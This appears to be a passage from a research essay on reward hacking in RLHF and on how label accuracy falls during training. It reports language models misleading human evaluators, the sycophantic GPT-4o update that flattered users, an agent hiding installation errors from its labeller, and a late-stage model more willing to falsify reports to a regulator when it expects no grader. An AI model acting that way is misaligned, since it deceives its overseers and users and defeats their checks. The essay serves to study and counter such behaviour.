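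This is good evidence that label accuracy can fall during training, but the size of the fall may differ in other settings. The models were small by today's standards, the time limits were short, and the programming reward came from tests instead of labels. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The models they trained on true correctness for comparison became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. The flawed reward was therefore a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

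A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured related effects. After RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" became 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric 6.1% more common. These results support the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but they are less direct evidence than a count of people's mistakes.

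*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared a handful of public models before and after preference training with DPO, and found no significant difference in how often they faked compliance with harmful requests by giving deliberately useless answers (p = 0.44). With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. Faking compliance also differs from persuading a labeller that a wrong answer is right.

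### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A system can also win approval by agreeing with people or praising them, which researchers call sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Sharma and colleagues that sycophancy sometimes leads people to approve flawed answers, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The main experiments used ordinary prompts, but in the part that tested whether the model could mislead people, the researchers explicitly instructed it to deceive them. That part therefore doesn't show that ordinary training leads a model to deceive people.

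In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

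A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 lower. At 60%, it is 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that originally wrote both answers equally often would go from writing the frank one 55 times as often to writing the flattering one 7 times as often. The users' ratings are as accurate as before, but they now determine which answer the policy writes more often.

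OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. It had no test specifically for sycophancy. The trial relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was a poor check on whether that approval had become misleading.

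This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, which OpenAI users quote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Sycophancy also makes it harder to check an answer by questioning the system. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. The paper suggests that RLHF taught the models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, which is plausible, but the researchers couldn't examine the models' internals to test it. Whatever the cause, a labeller who asks the question and sees the answer change has learnt little about which answer was right.

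### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data may not hold under a new policy, because people change their decisions in response. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher.

Suppose unemployment is 6% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. While people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation has 5% unemployment. If a government then holds inflation at 4% to keep unemployment at 5%, unemployment returns to 6% once people expect 4% inflation.

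A developer makes a similar mistake if she measures how well approval tracks quality in the starting policy's answers and assumes that the relationship will hold throughout training. The comparison is imperfect because Lucas was concerned with people who change their behaviour. The labellers who believed invented court rulings didn't change theirs, but selection changed the answers they saw.

The installation example is closer to Lucas's. The meaning of a silent log depends on the agent's policy, so a labeller should revise her suspicion as the agent changes. If she knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors, she would treat a silent log as a failure worth −5 and prefer honest logging. Lang and colleagues show that labellers who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average value correctly. But an agent retrained on these labels would start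 to log its errors. If the labeller then became less suspicious of silent logs, the agent would again get better labels by hiding errors.

Many economists responded to the Lucas critique by modelling people's expectations and tastes directly, hoping that these would stay the same when policy changed. Modelling a labeller's beliefs is a similar strategy. But Sergi, writing on the history of macroeconomics, describes a disagreement about what the strategy achieves. One school held that a model built on individual decisions is stable by construction, while Keynesian economists wanted statistical evidence of stability. Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, likewise treated the critique as a hypothesis to test and complained that few had tested it.

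Demanding evidence is the better approach in reward modelling. A belief model fitted to labellers' reactions to early outputs might also fail on later ones, for instance if labellers trust the system more as its writing becomes more fluent.

### Fresh labels, assistants and checkable tasks

A developer can reply that reliable labelling is a domain assumption, in Musgrave's sense, and that she can restrict training to the domain where it holds. She might collect fresh labels as the policy changes, help the labellers, or train mainly on tasks whose results she can check.

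Fresh labels can correct a reward model that no longer matches labellers' judgements, as in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. But they can't correct mistakes that labellers repeat. If people believe the invented court ruling, they will approve it again in the next round. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged the model's outputs directly, and they made more mistakes after it was trained than before. The GPT-4o update is evidence against relying on fresh feedback alone, since OpenAI had users' ratings and a trial of the new model.

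Better information may help more than newer labels. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after simulating an answer's consequences. A user might approve of a confident recommendation to buy a camera, but not after seeing that the camera lacks a feature she needs. This addresses people's mistaken predictions about what will happen, whereas Lang and colleagues study what labellers can't see about what has already happened. The method's value depends on how realistic the simulated consequences are.

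Li and colleagues use a second AI model, the monitor, to look for deception by the agent. The monitor sees everything the agent did and either describes a deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, checks the claim. The monitor scores c for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for any mistake. The agent receives its apparent reward minus a multiple of the monitor's score.

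In the installation example, hiding errors looks better than logging them by an average of 1 per attempt, and half of all attempts have a failure to hide. If a monitor exposes every hidden failure, a penalty above 2 for each one removes the advantage. If it exposes only half of them, the penalty has to be above 4.

Li and colleagues prove that no solution of this game involves deception if the verifier is perfect, the penalty is large enough, and some truly best policy is honest. The result still holds if the verifier's average scores are each wrong by less than c/2. When there is no deception, the correct report should score 0 and a false accusation −c, so with errors this small the correct report still scores higher.

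That condition must hold for the verifier's worst error on any behaviour the agent could produce. A verifier that is nearly always right could still fail to meet it because of one rare kind of deception, and training would tend to push the agent towards that kind. Stable accuracy is therefore still an assumption, but about the verifier rather than the labeller.

In experiments with models of four to eight billion parameters, the method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-play. In a simulated shopping task, it raised success without deception by 39.8%. The gains persisted when a weaker monitor supervised a stronger agent. The results are encouraging for automated checking, but the verifier was a language model, so they don't show how much such assistance would improve people's labels. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers seldom tested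 labeller-assistance methods on errors that mislead people.

Tasks that can be checked automatically avoid this problem only if the check covers what matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their models improved. When they rewarded passing two simple tests, which is also an automatic check, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

A system may also behave well only when it expects to be checked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning in the family of OpenAI's o3 model, giving each version different beliefs about how a grader would judge it. In one task, the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The early version's willingness to lie hardly depended on these beliefs, but the late version's depended on them a lot. The same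 pattern appeared in a second task. The paper interprets this as plausible evidence of growing reward-seeking. If that is right, accurate labels on graded work may be weak evidence of how the system behaves when it expects no grader.

### Measuring accuracy during training

A developer who wants to replace the assumption of fixed label quality has to measure label accuracy on the trained system's outputs as well as the starting policy's. The error rate ε, which is constant in the formulas for random labelling errors, would then vary with the stage of training.

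*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) contains part of what such a measurement needs. Two of its authors each labelled 200 comparisons between a trained policy's answers and reference answers, drawn from every saved stage of training, and agreed on 78% of them. But the researchers pooled the stages, so the figure doesn't show whether agreement fell during training. It also doesn't measure how accurate the labels were.

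A better study would give labellers outputs from several stages of training in random order, with their usual time and information. Experts would then judge the same outputs using the full record, including hidden tests, sources and error messages. Detecting a fall in labeller accuracy from 85% to 75%, with a threshold of twice the standard error, would take about 126 expert-checked comparisons from each stage. With 20 per stage, the study could detect only a fall of about 25 percentage points or more.

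A developer can get a warning before starting reinforcement learning. In the example with 1% overrated answers, 200 random answers from the starting policy would contain about two of them, which experts might dismiss as isolated mistakes. She could instead generate 100 answers to each of 200 prompts and send the experts only the answer that the reward model scores highest for each prompt. If the reward model has learnt the labellers' mistake, about 127 of those 200 answers will be overrated.
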